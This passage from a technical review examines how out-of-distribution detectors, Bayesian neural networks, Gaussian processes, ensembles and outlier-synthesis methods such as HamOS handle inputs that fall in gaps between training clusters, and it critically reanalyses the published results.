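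The paper's remedy uses DINOv2, a network trained on varied images, as a teacher. During training, the new network also learns to reproduce the part of the teacher's embedding that doesn't separate the classes. For a ResNet-50, this method reduced the average FPR95 of kNN distance by 12.9 percentage points on images from other sources. On satellite images, it increased the number of directions in which the embeddings varied appreciably from 8.1 to 15.9.

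Using the teacher's embeddings alone wouldn't be enough. A detector built on them accepted only 1.1% of images from other sources, but 81.2% of images from classes withheld from the same dataset. A withheld tissue type resembles the known types far more than a street scene does, so it is more likely to fall between their clusters. The new training method improved detection of the withheld classes too, but only slightly.

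## Errors and error bars of regression models between clusters

If a detector misses a gap point, the model makes a prediction for it. In regression, the harm depends on the size of the error and whether the model's error bars are wide enough to warn the user.

The error in a gap depends on how sharply the true function bends there. Suppose a model draws a straight line across a gap of width $w$ and the line meets the true function at both edges. If the function's second derivative never exceeds $M$ in size within the gap, the error is at most

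$$\frac{M w^2}{8}.$$

For example, take the earlier clusters from 0 to 1 and from 3 to 4, and let the true function be $x^2$. Then $M = 2$ and $w = 2$, so the limit is 1. The error reaches this limit at the midpoint, where the line predicts 5 and the true value is 4. A gap twice as wide could have four times the error. The limit is useful only if we know how sharply the function can bend. If the function had a narrow peak at 2.0, nothing in the training data would reveal it.

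Outside the clusters, an input has training data on only one side, and errors can grow without limit. A regression tree, which predicts a constant between its splits, would predict 16 for every input above 4. Its error would be 9 at an input of 5 and 84 at an input of 10. In the gap between the clusters, the same tree predicts either 1 or 9, and its error never exceeds 5.

### Lazebnik's experiment

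Lazebnik measured the errors of trained models on gap and outside points in synthetic data. He generated each feature independently by adding one to 20 standard distributions, such as Gaussian, uniform or exponential. He then picked two intervals between −100 and 100 and kept only the values that fell in them. (The printed rule requires a value to be in both intervals, which is impossible, so he presumably means either.) Each dataset has 1 to 50 features and 100 to 100,000 samples.

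Lazebnik generates the target, the number to predict, with a random formula that uses all the features, and he adds noise to both the features and the target. He chooses a model for each dataset with TPOT, a program that searches combinations of models and preprocessing steps, using 20 rounds of 50 candidates. He measures the root-mean-square error (RMSE) for each combination of in-distribution (ID), gap and outside features, and divides it by the average RMSE on ID points. He averages the results over 100 repetitions.

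The heat map shows the error for different shares of gap and outside features. The table gives the results when all the OOD features are of one kind.

| Share of features that are OOD | Normalised error, gap | Normalised error, outside |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 0.91 | 1.28 |
| 50% | 2.90 | 3.73 |
| 80% | 5.02 | 6.87 |
| 100% | 6.11 | 9.35 |

Errors were 29% to 53% larger for outside points at every share. With half the features in a gap and half outside, the error was 7.29, between the two extremes. Lazebnik also turned the tasks into classification problems by dividing the target's range into two to seven classes. The models again did worse on outside points, and they did worse on some mixtures of gap and outside features than on either kind alone.

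The sizes of these errors are hard to interpret. Dividing by the ID error should give about 1 when no feature is OOD, but the heat map shows 0.04. The map may instead show the increase over the ID error. In that case the errors in the last row would be about 7.1 and 10.4 times the ID error, and outside points would still be worse. The values for a single kind of OOD also rise very smoothly. For outside points, each 10% step adds 0.07 to 0.09 more error than the previous step did. The values for mixtures are much more erratic. With 20% of features outside, raising the share of features in gaps from 10% to 20% lowers the error from 2.63 to 1.53. Lazebnik doesn't explain either pattern.

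The normalisation also affects comparisons between datasets. With five features, the normalised error rose from 4.41 with 100 samples to 8.63 with 100,000. More data probably reduced the ID error that Lazebnik divides by, rather than making the OOD predictions worse.

The comparison doesn't match gap and outside points by distance from the data. Only outside points can be arbitrarily far away, so distance alone could explain the difference. The wide detection threshold also limits the gap points to the middles of wide gaps, where errors are probably larger than near the edges.

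The features are independent and each has two allowed intervals, so with $n$ features the ID region consists of $2^n$ separate boxes. Ten features give 1,024 boxes, but 50 give about $10^{15}$, so even 100,000 samples leave nearly all of them empty. A new ID point then usually lands in a box without training data. Lazebnik's labels don't show this because they are based on each feature separately. Real features are usually correlated, so the results may not carry over to real data.

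### Error and distance from the data

Environmental scientists have studied how errors grow with distance because they often train a model on a few field samples and then use it to map a whole continent. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, propose a dissimilarity index for deciding where such a map is reliable. They scale each predictor by its standard deviation, multiply it by its importance in the trained model, and calculate

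$$\text{DI}(x) = \frac{\min_i d(x, x_i)}{\bar d},$$

where $\bar d$ is the average distance between pairs of training points. This is a nearest-neighbour distance with $k = 1$ and weighted features. The "area of applicability" is the region where the index is below a threshold.

They tested it on 972 simulated mapping tasks for Europe, using 19 real climate variables as predictors and a simulated response, so that they knew the true value everywhere. Each task had 25 to 100 randomly placed training samples, and the model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many regression trees. With the threshold at the 95th percentile of the training points' own index values, the average error inside the area almost exactly matched the cross-validation estimate, while the error outside was much larger.

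In one task with 50 samples, RMSE was 0.07 inside the area of applicability and 0.38 outside it. The correlation between the dissimilarity index and the size of the error was 0.71 with importance weights and 0.62 without them. According to the documentation of the R package *waywiser* (2023), which implements the method, error often increases with the index.

These results don't show how much of the error occurs in gaps. The map for that task marks the Alps and the west coast of Norway as particularly unlike the training data, and both probably have climates near the extremes for Europe. Many of the points with large errors may therefore be outside points. The closest evidence on how error varies with position is Bonnasse-Gahot's finding that networks misclassified images more often when the images were inside the convex hull but far from any training image. Meyer and Pebesma warn that a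 high index doesn't always mean a large error, and that the relationship will be weaker when the predictors explain less of the response.

The threshold depends on how the user divides the data into folds, the groups that cross-validation holds out in turn, and this choice affects whether gaps are flagged. Meyer and Pebesma measure each training point's distance to the nearest training point in a different fold. For the 22 training points at intervals of 0.1 from 0 to 1 and from 3 to 4, random folds make most of these distances 0.1, so the threshold is small and flags most of the gap. If each cluster is its own fold, the distances run from 2.0 to 3.0 and the threshold is about 3.0. The area then includes the whole gap, because no point in the gap is more than 1.0 from the data.

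The wider area is justified if the user also accepts the larger error estimate that comes with it. The estimate is larger because holding out whole clusters tests how well the model predicts one cluster from the others. In a test with clustered samples, Meyer and Pebesma estimated an RMSE of 0.039 by holding out whole clusters and 0.021 with random folds. The true errors inside the corresponding areas were 0.043 and 0.024.

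Like any nearest-neighbour test with $k = 1$, the index is sensitive to stray samples. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes a later addition that counts the training points within the threshold distance, so a location near a single stray sample gets a low count.

Materials scientists use density for the same purpose. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (Schultz et al., 2024) estimates the density of the training data by placing a kernel on each training point. It labels predictions as out-of-domain when the model's error, relative to the spread of the property, is larger than that of a simple baseline. A cutoff on density predicted these labels accurately. *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024) sets such cutoffs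 for models of 33 properties. *A Simple and Scalable Kernel Density Approach for Reliable Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) speeds up the density estimate for atomic simulations by using only the nearest neighbours.

As with the one-class support vector machine, a kernel density reveals a gap only if the kernels are narrow compared with it.

### Where a Bayesian network's error bars come from

An ordinary neural network has one value for each weight and gives one prediction for each input, whereas a Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights. The distribution before training is called the prior, and the training data update it to a posterior, which favours weights that fit the data. Each set of weights drawn from the posterior gives a slightly different function, and the spread of these functions' predictions at an input is the error bar.

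With two clusters, every plausible function must pass close to the data in both. The functions can differ in the gap between the clusters, so the error bars should widen there.

Computing the exact posterior is impractical for all but the simplest networks, so users approximate it. Mean-field variational inference gives each weight an independent Gaussian distribution and adjusts the means and variances to match the posterior as closely as possible. The Laplace approximation fits one Gaussian around the best weights and keeps the correlations between weights. Its linearised version also replaces the network with a linear approximation around the best weights when making predictions. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples from the posterior itself and is slow, but researchers often use it as a reference.

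### Two clusters on a sine wave

*'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* compared inference methods on noisy points from a sine wave, with the inputs in two separate clusters. The network had one hidden layer of 50 units. With mean-field inference, the error bars were about as wide between the clusters as at the data. HMC and linearised Laplace gave narrow error bars at the data and wider ones between the clusters. The network and prior can therefore produce wide error bars in the gap, but the mean-field approximation removes them.

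The same paper also reports tests on real data, using "gap splits" of nine standard regression datasets. For each input feature, the researchers sorted the data by that feature, held out the middle third for testing and trained on the rest. The usual random splits can't test predictions in gaps because the test points come from the same regions as the training points.

They scored each method by its average log-likelihood on the test data. If the model predicts a mean $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, the log-likelihood of the true value $y$ is

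$$\log p(y) = -\tfrac12\log(2\pi\sigma^2) - \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Higher scores are better, and a model scores very badly if its errors are many times larger than its error bars. The table shows results for networks with one hidden layer and smooth (tanh) units, on the two datasets where the methods differed most.

| Method | Energy, random split | Energy, gap split | Naval, random split | Naval, gap split |
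|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set of weights | −1.12 | −104.53 | 5.48 | −260.25 |
| Mean-field | −0.82 | −100.16 | 5.79 | −385.33 |
| Variational, with correlations | −1.76 | −9.22 | 3.37 | 2.18 |
| Linearised Laplace | −0.82 | −6.49 | 6.40 | −15.66 |

On random splits, mean-field inference looked as good as linearised Laplace on the energy dataset and only slightly worse on naval, a ship propulsion dataset. On the gap splits, it did no better overall than a network with a single set of weights. A score of −385 corresponds to errors of around 28 predicted standard deviations. With ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, mean-field inference scored −1961.52 on the naval gap splits.

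The paper recommends linearised Laplace as the only method that did well on random splits and avoided catastrophic results on gap splits. However, linearised Laplace's score on the naval dataset fell by 22. Variational inference with correlated weights did better on that dataset's gap splits but worse on random splits.

On the other seven datasets, mean-field inference and linearised Laplace performed about equally well. A gap in one feature may matter little if the target hardly depends on that feature, or if the test points are still near training data in the other features. The naval data are unusual because most of their variation lies along a single direction, so removing the middle of one feature can remove the middle of the whole dataset.

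### Why independent weights fail

Two hidden units are enough to show the problem. Suppose the training data are at $x = -1$ and $x = 1$, both with a true value of 0, and the network is

$$f(x) = w_1\max(0, x+1) + w_2\max(0, x).$$

The model's output is 0 at −1, $w_1$ at 0, and $2w_1 + w_2$ at 1. It fits the training points at −1 and 1 whenever $w_2 = -2w_1$, whatever the value of $w_1$. If $w_1$ has a standard deviation of 1 and $w_2$ always equals $-2w_1$, the error bar is 0 at both training points and 1 halfway between them.

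When the weights are independent, variation in one can't offset variation in the other, so the variance at 1 is $4\,\text{Var}(w_1) + \text{Var}(w_2)$, at least four times the variance at 0. If the error bar is narrow at the training point, it must therefore be even narrower in the gap.

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove a general version of this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Suppose all the weights have independent Gaussian distributions. Take two inputs $p$ and $q$ on opposite sides of the origin, with the line between them passing through it, and a third input $r$ on that line that is closer to the origin than either. Then

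$$\text{Var}[f(r)] \le \text{Var}[f(p)] + \text{Var}[f(q)].$$

If the error bar is 0.1 at both $p$ and $q$, it can be at most 0.14 at $r$, however wide the gap. The same bound holds on a line parallel to one of the input axes if the line crosses the point where that input is zero and $r$ is closer to zero on that axis than both $p$ and $q$. These cases matter because users usually centre their data, which often puts the origin between the clusters.

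The proof splits the variance into two parts, where $\theta$ stands for the weights and biases of the first layer:

$$\text{Var}[f(x)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}[f(x)\mid\theta]\big] + \text{Var}\big[\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid\theta]\big].$$

With $\theta$ fixed and independent output weights, the variance is a constant plus a sum of squared hidden-unit outputs, each multiplied by the variance of its output weight. A squared ReLU output is zero up to some point and then rises as a parabola, so it is convex and can't bulge upwards between two points. A sum of convex functions is convex, so the first part is convex. Correlated weights would add covariance terms, which can be negative and so allow a bulge. The second part isn't always convex, but Foong and colleagues show that it is restricted enough for the bound to hold.

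They prove a stronger result for Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random hidden units and uses the spread of the resulting predictions as the error bar. If dropout doesn't affect the inputs, the second part is zero and the whole variance is convex. The error bar at a point between two others then can't exceed the larger of the error bars at those two points.

Changing the prior or the training method cannot remove these limits, because they apply to every setting of the approximation. But the theorems cover only networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, and the Gaussian bound covers only certain lines. Foong and colleagues found similar behaviour on lines between random points, and the same failure occurs with tanh units in the sine-wave experiment.

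### Deeper networks

In principle, this limit does not apply to networks with two hidden layers. Foong and colleagues prove that both approximations can then match any continuous mean and any continuous, non-negative variance as closely as desired on a bounded region. One hidden unit can control the mean, while another controls the variance through an output weight with mean 0 and variance 1.

In practice, training didn't find these solutions. Foong and colleagues compared the error bars with those of an infinitely wide network, for which they could calculate the exact posterior. Between two clusters in the plane, mean-field and dropout error bars were often around ten times too narrow, and adding layers didn't help. They also started training from weight distributions that already gave wide error bars in the gap, and training narrowed them. The training objective therefore causes at least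 part of the problem.

Farquhar and colleagues argued that the mean-field approximation becomes less restrictive as networks get deeper. Their evidence came from image-classification benchmarks such as ImageNet and from comparisons of weight distributions, so it doesn't contradict these results about predictions between clusters.

Narrow error bars in gaps can also make a model learn badly from new data. Active learning repeatedly adds the true value for the input where the model's error bar is widest. Foong and colleagues tried this on the naval dataset, starting from five labelled points and adding 50 more. The table shows the final RMSE. Always predicting the average would give an RMSE of about 1.

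| Method | One layer, widest error bars | One layer, random choice | Four layers, widest error bars | Four layers, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinitely wide network | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

With one layer, choosing points by mean-field error bars was far worse than choosing them at random. The method kept selecting points from the outer clusters and never sampled the clusters nearest the origin.

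### Gaussian processes

The infinitely wide network in these tests is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel $k(x, x')$ gives how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated. In the two-cluster test, the Gaussian process and HMC gave almost identical error bars, which widened between the clusters. The widely used radial basis function (RBF) kernel depends only on the distance between the inputs, unlike the kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network. The RBF kernel is the same Gaussian kernel as in the one-class support vector machine, with the width $\sigma$ now called the length scale $\ell$.

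The length scale sets how quickly the correlation fades. With noise-free training data, the variance at a new point is

$$\sigma^2(x) = 1 - k_x^{\top}K^{-1}k_x,$$

where $k_x$ contains the new point's correlations with the training points and $K$ contains the training points' correlations with each other. The table applies this formula to two training points at −1 and 1. The new points at 0 and 2 are both 1 unit from the nearest training point, and an error bar of 1 means that the data provide no information.

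| Length scale $\ell$ | Error bar at 0 (gap) | Error bar at 2 (outside) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 |

At the same distance from the nearest training point, the error bar is narrower in the gap between clusters than beyond the outer edge of the data, because the data on both sides of the gap help to determine the value there. This is reasonable if the length scale is right. If the true function varies faster than the length scale implies, the error bar in the gap will be much too narrow.

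### Later methods

*ELBOing Stein* (Rønning, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single mean-field approximation with a mixture of several, so the weights can be correlated across the mixture even though they are independent within each component. On a one-dimensional test with a gap between clusters, this method gave narrow intervals at the data and wide ones in the gap, for networks with 5 and 100 hidden units. With 100 units, ordinary mean-field inference also gave wider intervals in the gap, but its intervals at the data were too wide.

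The advantage was less clear on real data. Rønning and colleagues used gap splits that held out only the middle 10% of each feature, and they reported negative log-likelihood, where lower is better.

| Dataset | Stein mixture | Mean-field | Sampling (NUTS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 5.1 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Energy | 12.6 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Naval | −3.9 | −3.4 | 1,094.6 |
| Yacht | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

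Mean-field inference had a better average than the new method on five of the nine datasets and didn't fail on the naval dataset. The narrower gaps make this an easier test than holding out a third of the data. The reference sampler, an automatic form of HMC, failed badly on naval. Its prediction error there was also much larger than that of the other methods, so it may not have converged. A poor score on a gap split therefore doesn't always mean that a method can't produce wide error bars in gaps.

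Random forests can miss gaps too. Users often take the spread of the trees' predictions as an error bar, but Meyer and Pebesma point out that this spread needn't increase outside the data range or in large gaps. In the example with clusters from 0 to 1 and from 3 to 4, a standard tree splits about halfway between 1 and 3. Nearly every tree therefore makes the same prediction at 1.5 as at 1.0, so the error bar is no wider at 1.5. The predictions vary more only near 2.0, because the trees split in slightly different places.

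Some classifiers report high uncertainty in a gap but attribute it to the wrong cause. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) removed a central square from a dataset of two interlocking crescents, one per class. HMC most clearly distinguished uncertainty due to class overlap from uncertainty due to missing data. Another method attributed the uncertainty in the missing square to class overlap and reported uncertainty due to missing data only outside the training distribution.

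In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) tested ensembles, which are groups of separately trained networks whose disagreement serves as the error bar. With three clusters of training points on a line, the error bars of a ten-network ensemble became small between the clusters, even though its predictions there were wrong.

A common remedy adds a fixed random function to each network and trains a second function to cancel it at the training points. Whatever remains elsewhere is used as the uncertainty. This also failed between the clusters when the random functions came from ReLU networks. Those functions were almost straight lines, so another straight line that cancelled one of them at two clusters also cancelled it everywhere between them. Diaz-Bone and colleagues instead used random functions that approximate a Gaussian process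 with an RBF kernel. These functions vary within the gap, so the error bars stayed wide there even though the functions were cancelled at the clusters.

They then compared the methods on eight standard datasets, again holding out the middle third of a feature. AUROC measures how well the error bars separate ID points from gap points whose errors are larger than those of 90% of ID points. The correlation measures how closely the width of the error bars follows the size of the error.

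| Method | Average AUROC | Average correlation with error |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.734 | 0.304 |
| Random ReLU functions | 0.749 | 0.177 |
| Random RBF functions, $\ell = 0.25$ | 0.844 | 0.176 |
| Random RBF functions, $\ell = 0.5$ | 0.802 | 0.191 |

The RBF functions were the best at detecting these gap points, although the gain varied. With $\ell = 0.25$, their AUROC was 0.907 on the power dataset, where the ensemble's was 0.557, but only 0.603 on a robot-arm dataset. All the methods scored at least 0.99 on the naval dataset. The 0.844 is slightly optimistic because, of the several length scales tried, it comes from the one that did best on these same tests.

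Error bars that were wider in gaps didn't predict the size of the error any better. The ensemble's error bars had the highest correlation with the error, at only 0.304. The RBFs measure how far an input is from the training data and don't use the training targets, so they give a wide error bar in a gap even where the true function is a straight line and the prediction is accurate.

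## Training detectors on artificial points placed in the gaps

Changing a detector's score doesn't move a network's embeddings, but training the network on outliers can move the embeddings of real data further from where unfamiliar inputs might land. Outlier exposure does this with a large collection of real OOD images, which may look nothing like the inputs a user will encounter. *BootOOD* (2025) adds that training one classifier to handle many kinds of outlier can lower its accuracy on ID images. Artificial outliers require only the ID data, but someone has to choose where to place them.

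### Points around the clusters

In 2018, in a separate paper from the one on their Mahalanobis detector, Lee and colleagues trained a generator to make points near the edge of the training data. They trained the classifier alongside it to give low-confidence predictions on those points. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested this method on two round clusters centred at (−10, 0) and (10, 0). The generated points lay close to the clusters but left parts of the boundary uncovered.

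Vernekar and colleagues improved the coverage by placing artificial points close around both clusters themselves, but the classifier was still confident about many points far away. Giving the artificial points their own "reject" class fixed this. However, the test points were spread evenly over a square 100 units wide. The area directly between the clusters makes up less than 1% of that square, so a classifier could fail throughout the gap and still do very well on this test.

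The same group then proposed a generator with better coverage. In *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) trained an autoencoder on pictures of digits or clothing. They made some outliers by adding noise to real images in directions that the autoencoder can't produce, and others by decoding points from the edge of each class's cloud in the compressed space. Some of the second kind could fall between classes.

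The results varied. A classifier trained on the digits 0 to 4 accepted 3.7% of handwritten letters, compared with 25.3% for plain confidence, but it accepted 23.0% of the digits 5 to 9, compared with 18.2%. With clothing, the method reduced the share of unseen-class images accepted from 73.5% to 19.7%. Of the inputs in these tests, unseen classes from the same dataset are the most likely to fall in the gaps between training clusters, but the paper doesn't report where their embeddings fell.

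Later methods create outliers directly as embeddings. Virtual Outlier Synthesis (VOS; Du et al., 2022) fits a Gaussian to each class and samples outliers from its low-probability edge. Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis (NPOS; Tao et al., 2023) adds Gaussian noise to training embeddings that are far from their neighbours.

In high dimensions, points scattered around a cluster rarely fall in a gap between clusters. In 128 dimensions, fewer than one in a hundred million random directions from one cluster is within 60° of the direction to a given second cluster.

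### Points between the clusters

Mixing embeddings from two classes puts points between them by construction. Zhan and colleagues did this in 2021 for chatbots, which need to recognise requests that match none of the intents they know, such as booking a flight. They drew two embeddings $h_a$ and $h_b$ from different intents and used

$$h = \theta h_a + (1-\theta) h_b$$

as an outlier, with $\theta$ chosen at random between 0 and 1. They also used sentences from other datasets as outliers.

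Some mixtures land inside a cluster, because $\theta$ can be close to 0 or 1. If the clusters fill the ranges 0 to 1 and 3 to 4, about 32% of mixtures would land inside one. Training on these mixtures would teach the network to reject ordinary inputs.

Li and Zhang (2025), in *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start between clusters and then move outwards. Their method, HamOS, adds a second output to a classifier, which turns each image into a vector of length one with 128 numbers (256 for ImageNet). It stores recent ID vectors for each class and makes new outliers at every training step:

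1. For each class, find the four closest other classes. For each pair, start at the rescaled midpoint of the two class means, $b = (\mu_u+\mu_v)/\lVert \mu_u+\mu_v\rVert$.
2. Score a point $z$ by the average of its kNN distances to the two classes, $P(z) = \tfrac12\,[\,r_k(z; u) + r_k(z; v)\,]$. For CIFAR, $k$ is 200 out of 1,000 stored vectors per class.
3. Move the point by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the sampler that also serves as a reference for Bayesian networks. It gives the point a random push and follows its path over a landscape with energy $-\log P(z)$, so the point tends towards higher scores.
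4. Reject the new position if its highest class probability is more than about 10% above the midpoint's. The method estimates these probabilities from the stored vectors.
5. Repeat the move five times and keep the positions. This gives 20 outliers per class.

Li and Zhang note that the score is low between the clusters and high at the periphery. For example, take the 22 training points from 0 to 1 and from 3 to 4, with $k = 1$. The midpoint at 2.0 is 1.0 from both clusters, so it scores 1.0, while the outside point at 5.0 scores 2.5. Even 0.5, in the middle of a cluster, scores 1.25, because it is 2.5 from the other cluster. Moving points toward higher scores would therefore take them out of the gap and sometimes into a cluster, so the method needs the rejection step. The kNN distance itself can be low at a midpoint in high dimensions, for the geometric reasons given earlier.

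Training then combines the usual classification loss, a loss called CIDER that packs each class around its mean and spreads the means apart, and a loss on the $M$ outliers:

$$L = \frac{1}{MC}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{C} \log p_j(z_i), \qquad p_j(z) = \frac{\exp(z^{\top}\mu_j/\tau)}{\sum_l \exp(z^{\top}\mu_l/\tau)}.$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes and $\tau$ is a constant. Li and Zhang intend this loss to make an outlier unlikely to belong to any class. As printed, though, the loss is lowest when the outlier is certain to belong to one class and highest when all classes are equally likely, so the sign is probably a misprint.

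The artificial outliers are vectors with no corresponding images, so the loss can only move the class means and, with them, the embeddings of real images. The network never trains on unfamiliar images, so the embedding of one, such as a photo of a dog, can still land in the cat cluster.

After training, HamOS detects OOD inputs with an ordinary kNN distance and a single threshold. Such a detector still misses points in narrow gaps between clusters, so training helps only if it changes the embeddings.

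### Results

Li and Zhang fine-tuned trained networks for 20 epochs with HamOS and with several competing methods. The table shows average FPR95 in percent. The confidence and kNN columns use the original networks. CIDER is the closest comparison because HamOS uses the same loss and adds outliers.

| Training data and OOD sets | Confidence | kNN distance | CIDER | VOS | NPOS | HamOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
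| CIFAR-10, five standard sets | 32.2 | 22.9 | 16.3 | 42.4 | 14.4 | 10.5 |
| CIFAR-100, five standard sets | 59.8 | 57.0 | 49.6 | 58.6 | 51.4 | 46.7 |
| ImageNet, four standard sets | 57.9 | 46.6 | 46.3 | 46.0 | 50.4 | 44.6 |
| CIFAR-10, near sets | 50.5 | 33.5 | 28.1 | 65.2 | 29.1 | 25.1 |
| CIFAR-100, near sets | 57.8 | 61.0 | 60.6 | 71.2 | 66.4 | 62.3 |

The paper's headline improvements of 27.17% on CIFAR-10 and 5.96% on CIFAR-100 are relative. On CIFAR-10, HamOS lowered FPR95 by 3.9 percentage points compared with NPOS (from 14.39% to 10.48%), and on CIFAR-100 by 3.0 points compared with CIDER (from 49.64% to 46.68%). On ImageNet, the paper's 2.98% gain is over VOS and amounts to 1.4 points. The best competitor on ImageNet was PALM, which gives each class several means instead of one, and HamOS beat it by only 1.0 point.

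On the standard sets, the outliers seem to cause the improvement. Li and Zhang added them to four different training losses, and FPR95 fell every time, by 4 to 7 points on CIFAR-10 and by 3 to 9 points on CIFAR-100. Classification accuracy was about half a point lower than in the original networks, at 94.67% on CIFAR-10 and 76.12% on CIFAR-100.

HamOS did less well on the near sets for CIFAR-100 (CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet), shown in the last row of the table. It accepted more of these images than both plain confidence on the original network and CIDER without outliers. Its AUROC of 79.8% was slightly higher than theirs, but slightly lower than the 80.1% for kNN distance on the original network.

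### Do the outliers need to be in the gaps?

Li and Zhang tested how much the starting points matter by adding random noise to the midpoints. On CIFAR-10, FPR95 rose from 10.48% without noise to 11.83% at the highest noise level, and the worst result at any level was 12.61%. The highest level has a standard deviation of 0.2. In 128 dimensions, that makes the noise vector about 2.3 long, more than twice the length of the midpoint vector, so a typical starting point is about 66° from the midpoint. FPR95 at that level is still much lower than the 16.28% without outliers. Starting at the midpoints therefore seems to help only a little, although Li and Zhang conclude that the midpoints are essential.

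The outliers may not stay near the midpoints. Each step of the sampler turns the point through an angle equal to the length of its momentum times the step size. In 128 dimensions the random momentum has a length of about 11.3, so with a step size of 0.1 the angle is about 65°. A move consists of three steps, or about 194° in total, and the score's gradient is too weak to bend the path much. If the code follows the printed algorithm, the first move takes the point almost to the opposite side of the sphere, and the second brings it back to within about 20° of the midpoint. Li and Zhang's plots show outliers between the clusters, but two-dimensional plots can make distant points look surrounded.

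The way the points move affects detection. Replacing Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with a random walk, while keeping the same score, gave an FPR95 of 18.90% on CIFAR-10, which is worse than using no outliers. By contrast, reducing the step size to 0.01, which keeps the points closer to the midpoints, gave 12.29%. So outliers near the gaps can help, but the experiments don't show that their position in the gaps is the reason.

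### Costs and side effects

With $C$ classes there are $C(C-1)/2$ pairs, which is 45 for CIFAR-10, 4,950 for CIFAR-100 and 499,500 for ImageNet. To reduce computation, HamOS pairs each class with only its four closest classes. Using only the closest class gave nearly the same FPR95, 10.66% on CIFAR-10 and 47.42% on CIFAR-100, so covering every pair seems unnecessary for these test sets. However, an input between two dissimilar classes could still fall in a region where HamOS never starts generating points.

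Making the outliers is still slow with many classes. One batch takes 0.035 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 3.6 seconds for ImageNet. At that rate, making the outliers for 20 epochs on ImageNet's 1.28 million images, with 256 images per step, would take about 100 hours, compared with about 94 hours for VOS and 130 for NPOS.

HamOS also cannot target a gap within a class. If chihuahuas and great danes share the label "dog", it computes one mean for both breeds and never starts sampling between them. The CIDER loss may pull the breeds together and close the gap, but then a beagle's embedding could land in the merged cluster.

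A more basic objection is that some ID inputs, such as photographs of objects from several classes, belong between clusters. Training a detector to treat the space between two classes as OOD may make it reject these images. HamOS protects classification accuracy by keeping its classifier separate from the vectors it uses for detection, but the detector can still reject an image that the classifier would label correctly.

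The published results can't show how serious this problem is. FPR95 is measured with the share of rejected ID images fixed at 5%, so it doesn't change if ambiguous photographs replace blurry ones among those rejected. A direct test would compare how often the detector rejects ambiguous and ordinary ID images before and after training.

### Newer outliers

Recent methods mostly aim for outliers near the boundary of the ID data, which may or may not be in a gap. In *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026) start at a class mean and move in a direction in which the training data hardly vary. They choose the distance so that the outlier's Mahalanobis score falls between the 95th and 99th percentiles of held-out ID scores, which keeps the outliers from being trivially easy to spot or mixed up with real data. The outliers form a thin shell around each class,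 and the chosen directions don't depend on where the other classes are. Karzanov and Detyniecki report better results than earlier methods on tests with near-OOD images, which they define as images from the same subject area as the training data.

Other methods make images, so the network processes the outliers as it would real inputs. *BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) takes the ID embeddings closest to a boundary between classes, pushes them across it and turns the results into images with a diffusion model. This comes closest to making images for the gaps, although an embedding pushed too far would land in the next cluster. On CIFAR-100, BOOD's average FPR95 was 10.67%, compared with 40.31% for the best earlier method. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead edits real photographs, for example by gradually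 replacing a panda with the bamboo around it. A detector's score guides each change.

In *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, Regmi makes outliers without a diffusion model. The method finds the pixel changes that would most increase the score of an image's true class, then applies them so strongly that they destroy the object. Regmi tested it on models of cars and aircraft withheld from training. These are like the missing dog breed, so they plausibly fall in the gaps between training clusters. The table shows FPR95 in percent.

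| Withheld classes | Confidence | CIDER | VOS | NPOS | Regmi's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 63.8 | 89.0 | 57.3 | 68.7 | 47.9 |
| Cars | 58.2 | 89.0 | 63.2 | 89.1 | 40.8 |

NPOS did worse than plain confidence on both datasets, and VOS did worse on cars. A method's average score across easy OOD sets is therefore a poor predictor of how well it handles a missing class.

Regmi also reversed the pixel changes so that they lowered the score of the true class. This should move an image towards the boundaries with other classes, at least at first. FPR95 was then 60.2% on cars, about the same as for plain confidence, and 50.2% on aircraft. In this experiment, the outliers worked better when the changes raised the network's score for the true class.

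### Benchmarks don't label position

None of these experiments measures how many previously missed gap points a method now catches, because the standard benchmarks don't label test images as gap or outside. OpenOOD uses near and far sets, and Regmi groups test images by whether they share fine details or backgrounds with the training data. A method's average score could therefore improve even if it caught every outside image and missed every gap image.

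The angles Li and Zhang report for CIFAR-10 allow a rough check of whether OOD test images fall in the gaps between classes. After HamOS training, the class means are about 86° apart, so the midpoint of two means is 43° from each. If the ten means are evenly spaced, the point in the middle of all of them is about 67° from each, which is the furthest any mixture of the means can be from its nearest mean. The OOD test images are about 79° from the nearest class mean on average, so a typical one is outside the whole arrangement of class means and not in a gap.

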